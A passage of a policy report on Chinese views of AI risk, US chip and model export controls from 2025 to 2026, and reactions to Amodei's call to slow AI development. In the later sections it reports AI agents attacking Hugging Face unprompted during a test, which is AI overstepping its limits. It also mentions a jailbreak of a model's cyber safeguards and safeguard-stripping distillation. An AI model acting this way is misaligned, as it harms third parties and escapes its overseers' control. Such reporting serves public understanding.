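Chen Yun has more humanist reasons for focusing on concerns other than catastrophe. Her 2025 article *AI 时代的数智治理* ("Digital and intelligent governance in the age of AI") examines the debate between those who want to accelerate AI and those whose priority is aligning superintelligence with human values. She wants to move beyond stories of both technological utopia and doomsday, and is more concerned that people will become appendages of machines, as they did in early factories, that technology companies will gain feudal power, and that workers will lose their jobs. Her remedies include educational reform and international cooperation.

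The case for putting development first is clearest in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Escaping the trap of the nuclear analogy"), a 2025 article by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They object to proposals to control AI the way the world controls nuclear technology. They attribute these proposals to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, and to the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres.

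Su and Jia accept that AI and nuclear technology could both change the balance of power and cause disasters. But nuclear technology came from secret laboratories and has a limited range of uses, whereas AI develops through open research and becomes valuable by spreading into many industries. In this respect, they say, AI is more like solar power. Nuclear inspectors also know what they are looking for but not where it is hidden, while neither regulators nor developers can fully predict the dangers of AI.

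They therefore expect nuclear-style secrecy and restrictions to do harm. If only a few countries could obtain the technology, the "intelligence gap" between countries would widen and innovation would slow. Governments might also neglect other promising technologies, and controls designed for a different kind of danger could miss the most serious AI risks.

Su and Jia have a good case against copying nuclear controls wholesale, but it applies less well to frontier models than to AI in general. Frontier models depend on large data centres, which are much easier to find than software. Su and Jia also suggest controlling the components that allow AI to spread, rather than its final uses. Read literally, that principle could justify controls on chips.

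These authors mostly give other problems priority without proving that catastrophe is remote, and Su and Jia explicitly want serious AI risks brought under control. Party institutions also consider the worst case. In 2025, Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, warned of a "Chernobyl accident" in AI in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From two-stage prevention to four-stage avoidance"). Weng recommends transparency, safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems that can tolerate failure.

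### What surveys and word counts add

A few named authors are not enough to show how common a view is. *Survey*, by Corvino and Li, reports an April 2024 survey about AI of 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7.5 percent disagreed. Yet 60.7 percent thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, while about 26 percent thought it would be safe regardless of how much they cooperated, according to Corvino and Li's summary of the results.

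Students worried most about surveillance, then misinformation, then existential risk, and less about inequality and political tension. Surveillance is a sensitive subject in China, so ranking it first suggests that the students were not just repeating official concerns. But they attend two of China's most selective universities, and their opinions may differ from those of the public or of older experts. The answers also don't show whether students trust American motives, since a student can think cooperation is necessary and still doubt that the US government wants it. No survey of Chinese experts appears to have measured distrust of American motives directly.

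A larger body of evidence concerns military AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examined all 140 articles in China's largest academic database that had both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. The articles were published between 1988 and 2022 and totaled more than 800,000 characters. The study combined reading each article with counting words by software. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, whose name appeared more often than those of all other countries combined.

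The articles express both anxiety and admiration. Many authors concluded from the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy, announced in 2014, that Washington meant to use AI to preserve its military lead over China and Russia. They grew more alarmed two years later, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University wrote of intelligent warfare that "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". Most authors wanted China to learn from the Americans and close the gap. Only a few were cautious. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, for example, warned that hasty adoption could bring confusion and disorder to the armed forces.

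This is strong evidence that, long before Western warnings about frontier AI became prominent, Chinese strategists thought the United States wanted to stay ahead. It is much weaker evidence of how they received those warnings, because the search terms favoured articles about military uses, most authors worked for military institutes, universities and companies, and the sample ends in 2022. The articles were also public, so they give some insight into the armed forces' thinking but do not state their official position.

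### Censors, grants and translators

Censorship skews this evidence, because a Chinese scholar who thought the American chip controls were justified could hardly say so in print. The absence of that opinion from Chinese journals is therefore not evidence that few people hold it. Warnings about AI are safer to publish because Xi has spoken of unprecedented risks, though scholars still have reason to choose their examples carefully.

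Some Americans suspect that the Chinese discussion of AI risk is not genuine. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected China was not having a conversation about the risks like the American one. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that many of the scientists' warnings come from speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and were not promoted abroad, so Beijing is unlikely to have staged them to fool foreigners. Some experts may still exaggerate their concern to appear farsighted.

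Su and Jia, Weng, and Zhang Yanhua and Xu all acknowledge grants from the national social science fund, although one article rejects the nuclear analogy, another warns of an AI Chernobyl, and the last is about ideology. State funding evidently does not require authors to reach a single conclusion about AI risk, but it probably discourages them from concluding that China's own government is the main danger.

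The work of CISS also calls for some caution. Its founding chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister, according to the biography published with her essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. Dong's essay appeared in China Daily, and Xiao often writes in English for American readers, so both may sincerely hold their views and still be saying what Beijing wants foreigners to hear. Xue Lan's July 2026 interview about AI risks in the People's Daily, which Pekingnology translated, is better evidence that such concerns also reach readers in China.

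Translators also introduce bias through the texts they choose. CSIS chooses texts that will help Americans understand Chinese strategy, so it favours articles about rivalry. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence and collects "promising signals" that China might agree. Chinese scholars would seem preoccupied with hegemony to someone who knew only the CSIS translation, and with extinction to someone who knew only MIRI's collection.

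### Suspicious and worried at once

Suspicion of the United States and concern about AI often appear in the same text. Zhang Xin's commentary *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to keep a firm grip on the initiative in AI governance"), on the website of the Chinese-language Global Times, lists deepfakes, job losses and even loss of control among the dangers of AI. Zhang Xin then accuses some Western countries of trying to use AI to contain others, and says these attempts have increased AI's security risks.

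Cai Cuihong of Fudan University combines the two views in a more academic way. In *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides trap'?"), she argues that AI intensifies competition between great powers over technology, standards and narratives, but that shared dangers, connected supply chains and international communities of engineers make outright confrontation less likely.

Dong, Huang Rihan and Yao are also suspicious of the Western warnings but accept that the danger is real. Suspicion seems to have more effect on which remedy an author will accept than on whether the author sees a danger. Huang Rihan and Yao want China to lead, Dong wants several systems to compete, and Zhang Xin wants China to keep the initiative. Xiao, who worries about mistrust itself, is more willing to begin with joint work between the two rivals.

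But the most suspicious authors often worry about something other than frontier risk. Huang Rihan and Yao write at length about propaganda, stolen data and unemployment, and Zhang Xin mentions loss of control only in a list. These authors may support rules on forged videos and still resist limits on the most capable models.

### Chips, Huawei and the bomb

These scholars mostly cite recent technology disputes to explain why they distrust Washington. Huang Rihan and Yao refer to restrictions on the chip trade and the danger of a technological cold war. Zhang Xin cites technology blockades and the "small yard, high fence", an American phrase for strict controls on a narrow range of technology. Cai, in an August 2026 interview published by Fudan University, goes back to Trump's first term, when Washington put Huawei on its export blacklist and tightened investment screening and export licensing.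 But she says Trump's early AI policy was meant to preserve American leadership in general, not to target China specifically, because large models did not yet exist. Of the Chinese commentators named so far, only Ding Gang, the People's Daily editor, directly compared the current restrictions with the CoCom embargo.

Huang Rihan and Yao, Dong, and Xiao all refer to nuclear history, but none of them mentions the Yinhe, Iraq's missing weapons or India's disputes with its suppliers. Huang Rihan and Yao refer to the atomic bomb as an earlier revolution in warfare, Dong contrasts its obvious dangers with AI's uncertain ones, and Xiao admires Cold War arms control. Su and Jia, who write about nuclear controls in the most detail, consider them an unsuitable model for AI but do not describe them as having harmed China. They even observe that competition between the nuclear powers did not weaken their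 interest in working together against proliferation.

That is how the nonproliferation regime looks to a recognised nuclear state such as China. These few texts cannot represent a whole literature, but they suggest that China's diplomats bring grievances about the regime into the AI dispute more than its scholars do.

One apparent exception comes from the translation. In the English version, Huang Rihan and Yao want to end the division of the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots", the terms Jaswant Singh used to attack the nuclear order. The original Chinese words, 高地 (high ground) and 低谷 (low valleys), don't allude to the nuclear dispute.

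## Rules on who may buy chips and use models, 2025 to 2026

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the United States published a rule, usually called the diffusion rule, that put every country into one of three groups and limited how many American AI chips most of them could buy. The controls introduced in October 2022, and their later revisions, had applied to China, other countries under American arms embargoes, and places from which chips might reach them. The new rule also covered countries that had not been accused of diverting chips, such as Brazil, India, Poland and Switzerland.

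### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three groups. The top group was 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten of the European Union's 27 members. Their companies could generally keep buying the best chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to restricted buyers. The bottom group was China, Russia and the other embargoed countries, for which the existing restrictions did not change. Every other country was in the middle group.

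The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out what the middle group could buy. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence. Larger orders counted against a quota of 50,000 chips per country, which the bureau set for 2025 to 2027. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's could double its quota. A company that met American security standards could apply for "validated" status, which allowed it to buy up to 320,000 chips over two years outside the quota.

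The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that exporters would need a licence for the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and that the bureau would normally refuse it outside the allied group. The bureau did not think any existing model had reached that level. The rule did not cover open-weight models, and it exempted any closed model trained with less computing than the largest open-weight one, so the control would have narrowed as larger open-weight models were published.

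### What Brazil could have bought

Brazil was in the middle group. If it had bought 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s, then the standard chip for training large models, it would have needed 58 days to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in a large cluster it reaches perhaps 40 percent of that because chips spend time waiting for data. Together, the 50,000 chips would perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the threshold in five million seconds. The other figures were calculated the same way.

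| Buyer in Brazil | Chips allowed | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer without a licence, each year | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| All larger unvalidated buyers together, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | 58 days |
| The same buyers after an agreement with Washington | 100,000 | 29 days |
| One validated Brazilian company, over two years | 320,000 | 9 days |

These times assume that all the chips are in one cluster, whereas several companies and agencies would probably have shared a national quota.

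By late 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was running 100,000 H100s at a single site in Memphis. Brazil, with more than 200 million people, could have bought half that number by the end of 2027 under its basic quota. This was enough to train models as large as the biggest of 2024, but not to keep up with companies that were multiplying their computing power every year. The bureau intended this, and wrote that countries in the middle group could develop "any AI models short of the frontier". Even the limit of 320,000 chips for a validated company was meant to keep it about a year behind the leaders, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy*.

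The quotas would have let Brazilians use many more chips than Brazilian companies could own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips sold to validated American and allied companies did not count against a country's quota. An American cloud company could put up to 7 percent of its AI computing in Brazil and rent it to local customers, as long as it kept at least half of its total in the United States. The quotas thus mostly limited who could own large clusters, which would have mattered to a government that wanted a national AI industry but not to most hospitals and universities.

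### The argument for delay

The bureau emphasized frontier risk much more in justifying this rule than it had in 2022. Citing an American intelligence assessment, it repeated its December 2024 warning that models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. It gave the example of a model trained on data about chemicals or biological sequences that supplies instructions and troubleshoots failed experiments. It also worried about the theft of model weights, and saw some risk of this even in allied countries with good controls.

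The rule was meant to spread the most capable models in stages, so that people could learn what dangers each generation posed and develop protections before it reached more countries. This is the best safety argument for making other countries wait, because it gives the delay a purpose. But the rule did not require American developers to use the time to prepare defences, and Trump revoked Biden's order on safety reports a week later.

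The bureau again treated American leadership as a matter of national security. The White House wanted to keep "frontier training at home" and have the world's AI run "on American rails". Those phrases support the claim that Washington was seeking its own advantage, but they do not show that the bureau invented its worries about weapons and theft.

### "A game for the rich"

Guo Jiakun responded for China's foreign ministry the next day. Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI should not become "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy". In the same remarks, he accused the United States of splitting the world into tiers to maintain its supremacy.

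Guo was right about the tiers, and no developing country was in the top one. But the top tier was mainly a list of trusted allies, and wealth alone did not qualify a country for it. Switzerland, Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates were all in the middle tier. The rules barely changed China's own treatment, apart from making it harder to buy chips or rent computing power through other countries, so Guo was largely objecting on behalf of others.

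The European Union objected too. Two members of its executive, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, expressed concern about limits on some member states and described the union as an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. Their complaint was about trade and about being ranked below other allies, and they were not dismissing the danger of advanced AI. The union's own AI law, in force since the previous August, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold for weights.

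In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to a second tier. In doing so, it accepted much of the European complaint but did not address whether the dangers were real. An executive order that July, published in the Federal Register (2025), made it US policy to spread American AI abroad and so reduce other countries' dependence on AI from adversaries. The quotas never took effect, so the rule is mainly evidence of what Washington was prepared to do.

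### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Under the diffusion rule, anyone in a middle-group country could still use the most advanced American models over the internet, and the bureau cited this as a reason the rule would do little harm. In June 2026 the United States restricted that access.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards against dangerous uses such as cyberattacks. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department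 had issued the order. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, rather than try to sort customers by nationality. Its older models stayed available.

Most public information about the US government's reason for limiting foreign access came from Anthropic, which disagreed with that reason. The company understood that the government knew of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding weaknesses in software. In LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) also reported that officials had found ways to bypass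 the safeguards.

Anthropic objected that such a finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate. Anthropic also called the affair a misunderstanding and promised to restore access "as soon as possible", but gave no date, according to NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026). The company had itself said that such models could be dangerous, and two days before the order it had asked for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. Its objection was therefore to the evidence and the remedy.

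Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replied on social media that some things mattered more than revenue and ended with "America First. Always". Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted it in response. Given this dispute, the jailbreak may not have been the whole explanation.

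No foreign government appears to have protested publicly in the first days after the order. The order changed little for China, since Anthropic had already barred Chinese-owned companies from its services in September 2025. It mainly shut out customers in friendly and neutral countries, so it is weak evidence of a plan to contain China.

The order was also an odd response to a jailbreak, which works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The Commerce Department may have singled out foreigners because export law gave it power only over their access. The order still showed governments abroad that the US government could stop their citizens from using a leading model within a day, without warning and without publishing its evidence. People in China tell a similar story about the Yinhe losing its GPS signal.

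### Licences for five countries

On 16 November 2026 the bureau released another rule, which formally repealed the diffusion rule and replaced its quotas with a shorter list of countries. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion to China unusually likely. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the bureau will decide each application by its effect on American security, the quality of the country's export controls, and how well the country cooperates on enforcement.

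The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other senior officials, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). An earlier press report had included Norway and South Africa on the list, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Norway had been in the top group of the diffusion rule. The law firm Holland & Knight writes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that the new rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except in deals between approved companies.

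Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States are exempt in the five countries if the exporter files a monthly report on who received which chips, how many and where. The exemption has a security rationale, since American officials can more easily inspect and punish American companies, but it also gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft an advantage over local competitors. Head Topics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* describes the result in Singapore as a "two-tier operating environment".

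The November rule looks stricter for small local buyers than the diffusion rule it replaced. Under the diffusion rule, a Malaysian university could have bought 1,700 chips a year without a licence. The new rule abolished that allowance and appears to require a licence for even one chip. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, said those affected would include telephone companies, research institutes and national AI projects, because they want to own their chips. He expected new projects by companies with Chinese links to be delayed by months. Customers who rent from an American cloud company will be less affected.

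### Smuggled chips and rented chips

American officials respond to the charge of containment by pointing out that restricted chips have been reaching China. News' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) describes an American indictment in which smugglers allegedly used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummies, so that inspectors would see the dummies while the real servers went to China. If the allegation is true, a company's promise about where its servers are offers little assurance without careful checks.

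Much of the official concern was about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with data centres in Malaysia that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which it denies. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive four days before the rule appeared, after press reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The scandal increased the pressure on Washington to act, and it may explain the rule's timing better than any new discovery about AI's dangers.

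Unlike smuggling chips, renting them abroad was legal. A Chinese company could train a model on restricted chips in Malaysia without any chip crossing the Chinese border. The bureau itself had advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). However, Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 the bureau warned data centres that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military use.

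The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that chips rented abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If so, a ban on chip shipments alone would still allow much of what it was meant to prevent.

The November rule therefore requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere that gives companies based in China or another embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. On the assumptions used for Brazil, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so small Chinese customers can keep renting, but developers of frontier models need the bureau's permission.

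The rule exempts systems that only recommend goods or videos, on the ground that they do not pose the same security threat. A government that simply wanted to hurt Chinese companies would have had little reason to exempt them, so the exemption is some evidence that the rule's drafters tried to fit it to a security concern. However, such exemptions also please the companies that sell the chips.

Owners of existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue serving large Chinese customers. They bought the chips and signed contracts when this business was lawful, and the United States has since changed the conditions, as it did with the fuel for India's power station at Tarapur.

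### What Singapore and Malaysia said

Within hours, two Singapore ministries said they were studying the new US export controls on advanced semiconductors and exploring "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies", according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. They called Singapore a "trusted international business hub" and said they did not condone companies that used it to get round other countries' laws.

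Lawrence Wong, the prime minister, was more specific, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but he said his government could help American officials carry out checks there. Singapore had looked suspicious because Nvidia reported 22 percent of its global chip revenue from the country, while only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Wong explained that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to buyers elsewhere without entering the country. Singapore's customs officers therefore cannot see where many of the chips end up.

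Wong thought Singapore could manage the loss of some transit trade and was more worried about local companies and data centres. Singapore's police and customs had been investigating server purchases since February 2025. Washington was asking for stricter policing, but Singapore's home affairs ministry said that American law enforcement agencies had done little to help with the investigation despite repeated requests.

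Malaysia had more to lose because it had attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply, though he was unsure how the rule would affect their financing. Malaysia had already partly addressed American concerns. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, and a week before the November rule Johari said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

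The two governments worried about lost business and their reputation, and Wong asserted Singapore's sovereignty by saying whose laws it enforces. Neither government said that advanced AI was harmless or that Washington had invented the smuggling. Only Beijing alleged a hidden purpose. The two governments may have kept doubts private, since countries that depend on American chips have good reason to be polite. The rule gave them another reason by warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

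Inspections could settle part of the dispute over diversion. American officials inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, and Wong offered more inspections. Inspectors can check whether servers are where their owners say they are, but not whether a Chinese model trained on them is dangerous.

### Open-weight models as another supply

A country that cannot count on American models can download Chinese ones. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model. Once a ministry or university has the file and the server, no foreign government can disconnect the model the way the United States did with Fable 5. Local engineers can also adapt the downloaded model to their own language and laws.

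Governments close to Washington also use Chinese models. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme built a new version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen, having used Meta's Llama for earlier versions. It switched a year before the American licence rule, because Qwen handled the region's languages better. Chinese models can therefore attract users even without export controls, but the controls add to their appeal.

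Open-weight models do not remove the need for chips. Training a rival to the best models still takes a large cluster, and a locally owned company in Singapore or Brazil now seems to need an American licence to buy even one server with the usual chips for running a Chinese model. The company could rent from an American cloud provider, but it would then depend on the United States again.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the obvious alternative to American chips. Shortly before the diffusion rule came out, Ken Glueck of Oracle, an American cloud company with its own sales to protect, warned that low quotas would hand markets to Huawei. But in May 2025 the bureau said that using Ascend chips risked violating American export law, because they might contain American technology or have been made on machines that used it. Later that month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with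 Huawei chips and DeepSeek's model, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Other officials said the project was a private venture. The United States has made some countries apply for licences to buy American chips while warning them against the main Chinese supplier. Of all the measures in this period, that combination best supports the containment charge as it applies to countries other than China.

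Chinese open-weight models also weaken the safety case for restricting closed ones. Denying foreigners a model with imperfect safeguards helps little if they can download one of similar ability and train the safeguards out of it. The diffusion rule allowed for this by exempting closed models that open-weight ones had overtaken. Restricting a closed model still makes sense while it is clearly more capable, as Mythos was thought to be at cyberattacks, but that lead may last only months.

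The supply of Chinese models may not be secure either. Singh reports that developers in China fear Washington will restrict or ban their open-weight models. Beijing's draft controls of October 2026 could also stop Chinese companies from publishing their most advanced models. A country that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it, but may need the Chinese commerce ministry's consent to get the next version.

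## Amodei's call to slow down and Beijing's answer, September 2026

American AI companies lobbied hard over governments' chip rules. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking his own industry to slow down and Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Chinese officials and newspapers responded mainly to the request about chips.

### What Amodei asked for

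In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could advance AI systems faster than people could learn to understand and control them.

His other reason was an incident that July. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, though nobody had asked them to. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of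 billions of dollars of damage. He added that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

The botnet forecast is a guess, but the incident it is based on is well documented. Both companies he named were American.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check whether the company kept its safety promises and to report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

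Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to halt development. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei also said the slowdown should not end the United States' lead. A Chinese lead, he wrote, "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he wanted to stop "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries"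 and to keep democracies' lead "as large as possible".

Jake Sullivan had used nearly the same words about America's lead in 2022, but Amodei added a timeframe. He believed the measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a sentence quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Yet he wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

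### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. American developers object when a competitor does it with theirs without permission.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its model K3. He said Moonshot had built a platform to avoid detection by switching quickly between ways of accessing American models. NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China* reports that Amodei discussed distillation in a post the following week. He wrote that it needs much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets China build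 better models than its chips would otherwise allow. He thought it could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it.

K3 is an open-weight model. When Washington threatened to shut out Chinese open-weight models, about 200 Silicon Valley startups asked the Trump administration not to do so because their products are built on these models. Amodei responded to such concerns by saying that whether an authoritarian state backed the company mattered far more than whether the weights were open.

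A few days before the September essay, American agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency published an advisory on distillation. China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models on an industrial scale and accused Washington of politicising the issue, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026).

Press accounts differ on what the ministry was answering. Stan quotes the ministry as calling Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and criticises it for treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. ChinaTechNews connects the statement with the distillation allegations. That reading fits the quote better, because the FBI, unlike Amodei, acts for the United States. If that reading is right, the ministry did not make the mistake Stan describes.

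An expert trusted by both companies could check the claim about Moonshot, as inspectors checked the Yinhe, by comparing Anthropic's records with Moonshot's training data. The records should show which accounts sent suspicious numbers of questions, and the training data would show whether Moonshot used the answers. Neither company has much reason to volunteer, because Moonshot would have to show its data to an outsider and Anthropic would have to reveal how it detects copying.

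### What the Chinese replies said

The foreign ministry was the most authoritative body to answer the essay directly. When a reporter asked about Amodei's proposals on 14 September, its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. He called on all parties to work together and did not say the dangers were imaginary.

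Chen Yixin, one of China's top security officials, had published an essay the day before. He accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, which The Korea Times took to mean the United States. Chen also warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security and its critical information infrastructure. This is good evidence that the Chinese security establishment thinks AI is dangerous. The essay is weak evidence of how Beijing received Amodei's, because it appeared a day later and Chen had probably written most of it beforehand. Chen and Amodei each fear what the other's government could do with AI.

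The Global Times was much harsher. Its 13 September editorial conceded that the essay seemed on the surface to be about global AI security, but called it "packed with containment provisions" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Within days, Alberto's newsletter piece *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quoted the newspaper as saying that the aim was to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". It also attributed the newspaper's phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping. Alice Miller does not regard the newspaper's opinions as authoritative, but a reader of the newsletter would think Beijing had rejected the proposal at the highest level.

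Like Chinese commentators, the American journalist Shultz (2026) made the comparison with the Cold War in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, and noted that Amodei had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

The Global Times also interviewed three specialists for a news report that People's Daily Online republished on 14 September. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator, called the proposals inappropriate, groundless and hostile. He thought Amodei contradicted himself by saying the world needed China's cooperation while asking for restrictions to slow China down.

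Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic's closed ones on cost, performance and popularity with developers. In her view, Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technology to protect his company's advantage.

Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics and AI research at a Shenzhen institute and once worked with Amodei, came closest to saying that the danger was exaggerated. He argued that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to describe AI as more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, he said, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which makes it more important to politicians and more valuable to investors. But he also warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

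Xiang, too, wanted the major AI powers to reach some consensus on safety, and Xiao had argued all year for cooperation on AI accidents. In their published remarks, none of the three disputed what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. They said that Amodei stood to gain and that his remedies were one-sided.

### Which requests would help whoever was ahead

The one-sided requests are easier to identify if we suppose that Chinese companies are ahead. If the head of the leading Chinese company invited outside evaluators into every frontier laboratory, Americans would be a little safer from an escaped Chinese model. But Americans would immediately call it containment if he asked Beijing to cut off rare earths to American companies so that they fell further behind.

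| Amodei's request | Would it reduce danger whoever led? | Does it protect the American lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in every frontier company | Yes | No |
| Limits on the pace in democratic countries | Partly, since it leaves out other countries | No, and it may shrink the lead |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Yes, if each side can check the other | Not by itself |
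| No powerful chips or chipmaking equipment for China | Only by slowing one competitor | Yes |
| Action against smuggling and remote use of chips | Only by slowing one competitor | Yes |
| Action against unauthorised distillation | Somewhat, if copying strips out safeguards | Yes |

Distillation is the mixed case. A copied model may acquire much of the original's skill at finding software flaws without its tendency to refuse criminal requests, which would be dangerous in any country. A rule against unauthorised copying by anyone would address this. In the quoted remarks, Amodei asked only for action against companies in authoritarian countries, although a careless company in a democracy could make an equally dangerous copy.

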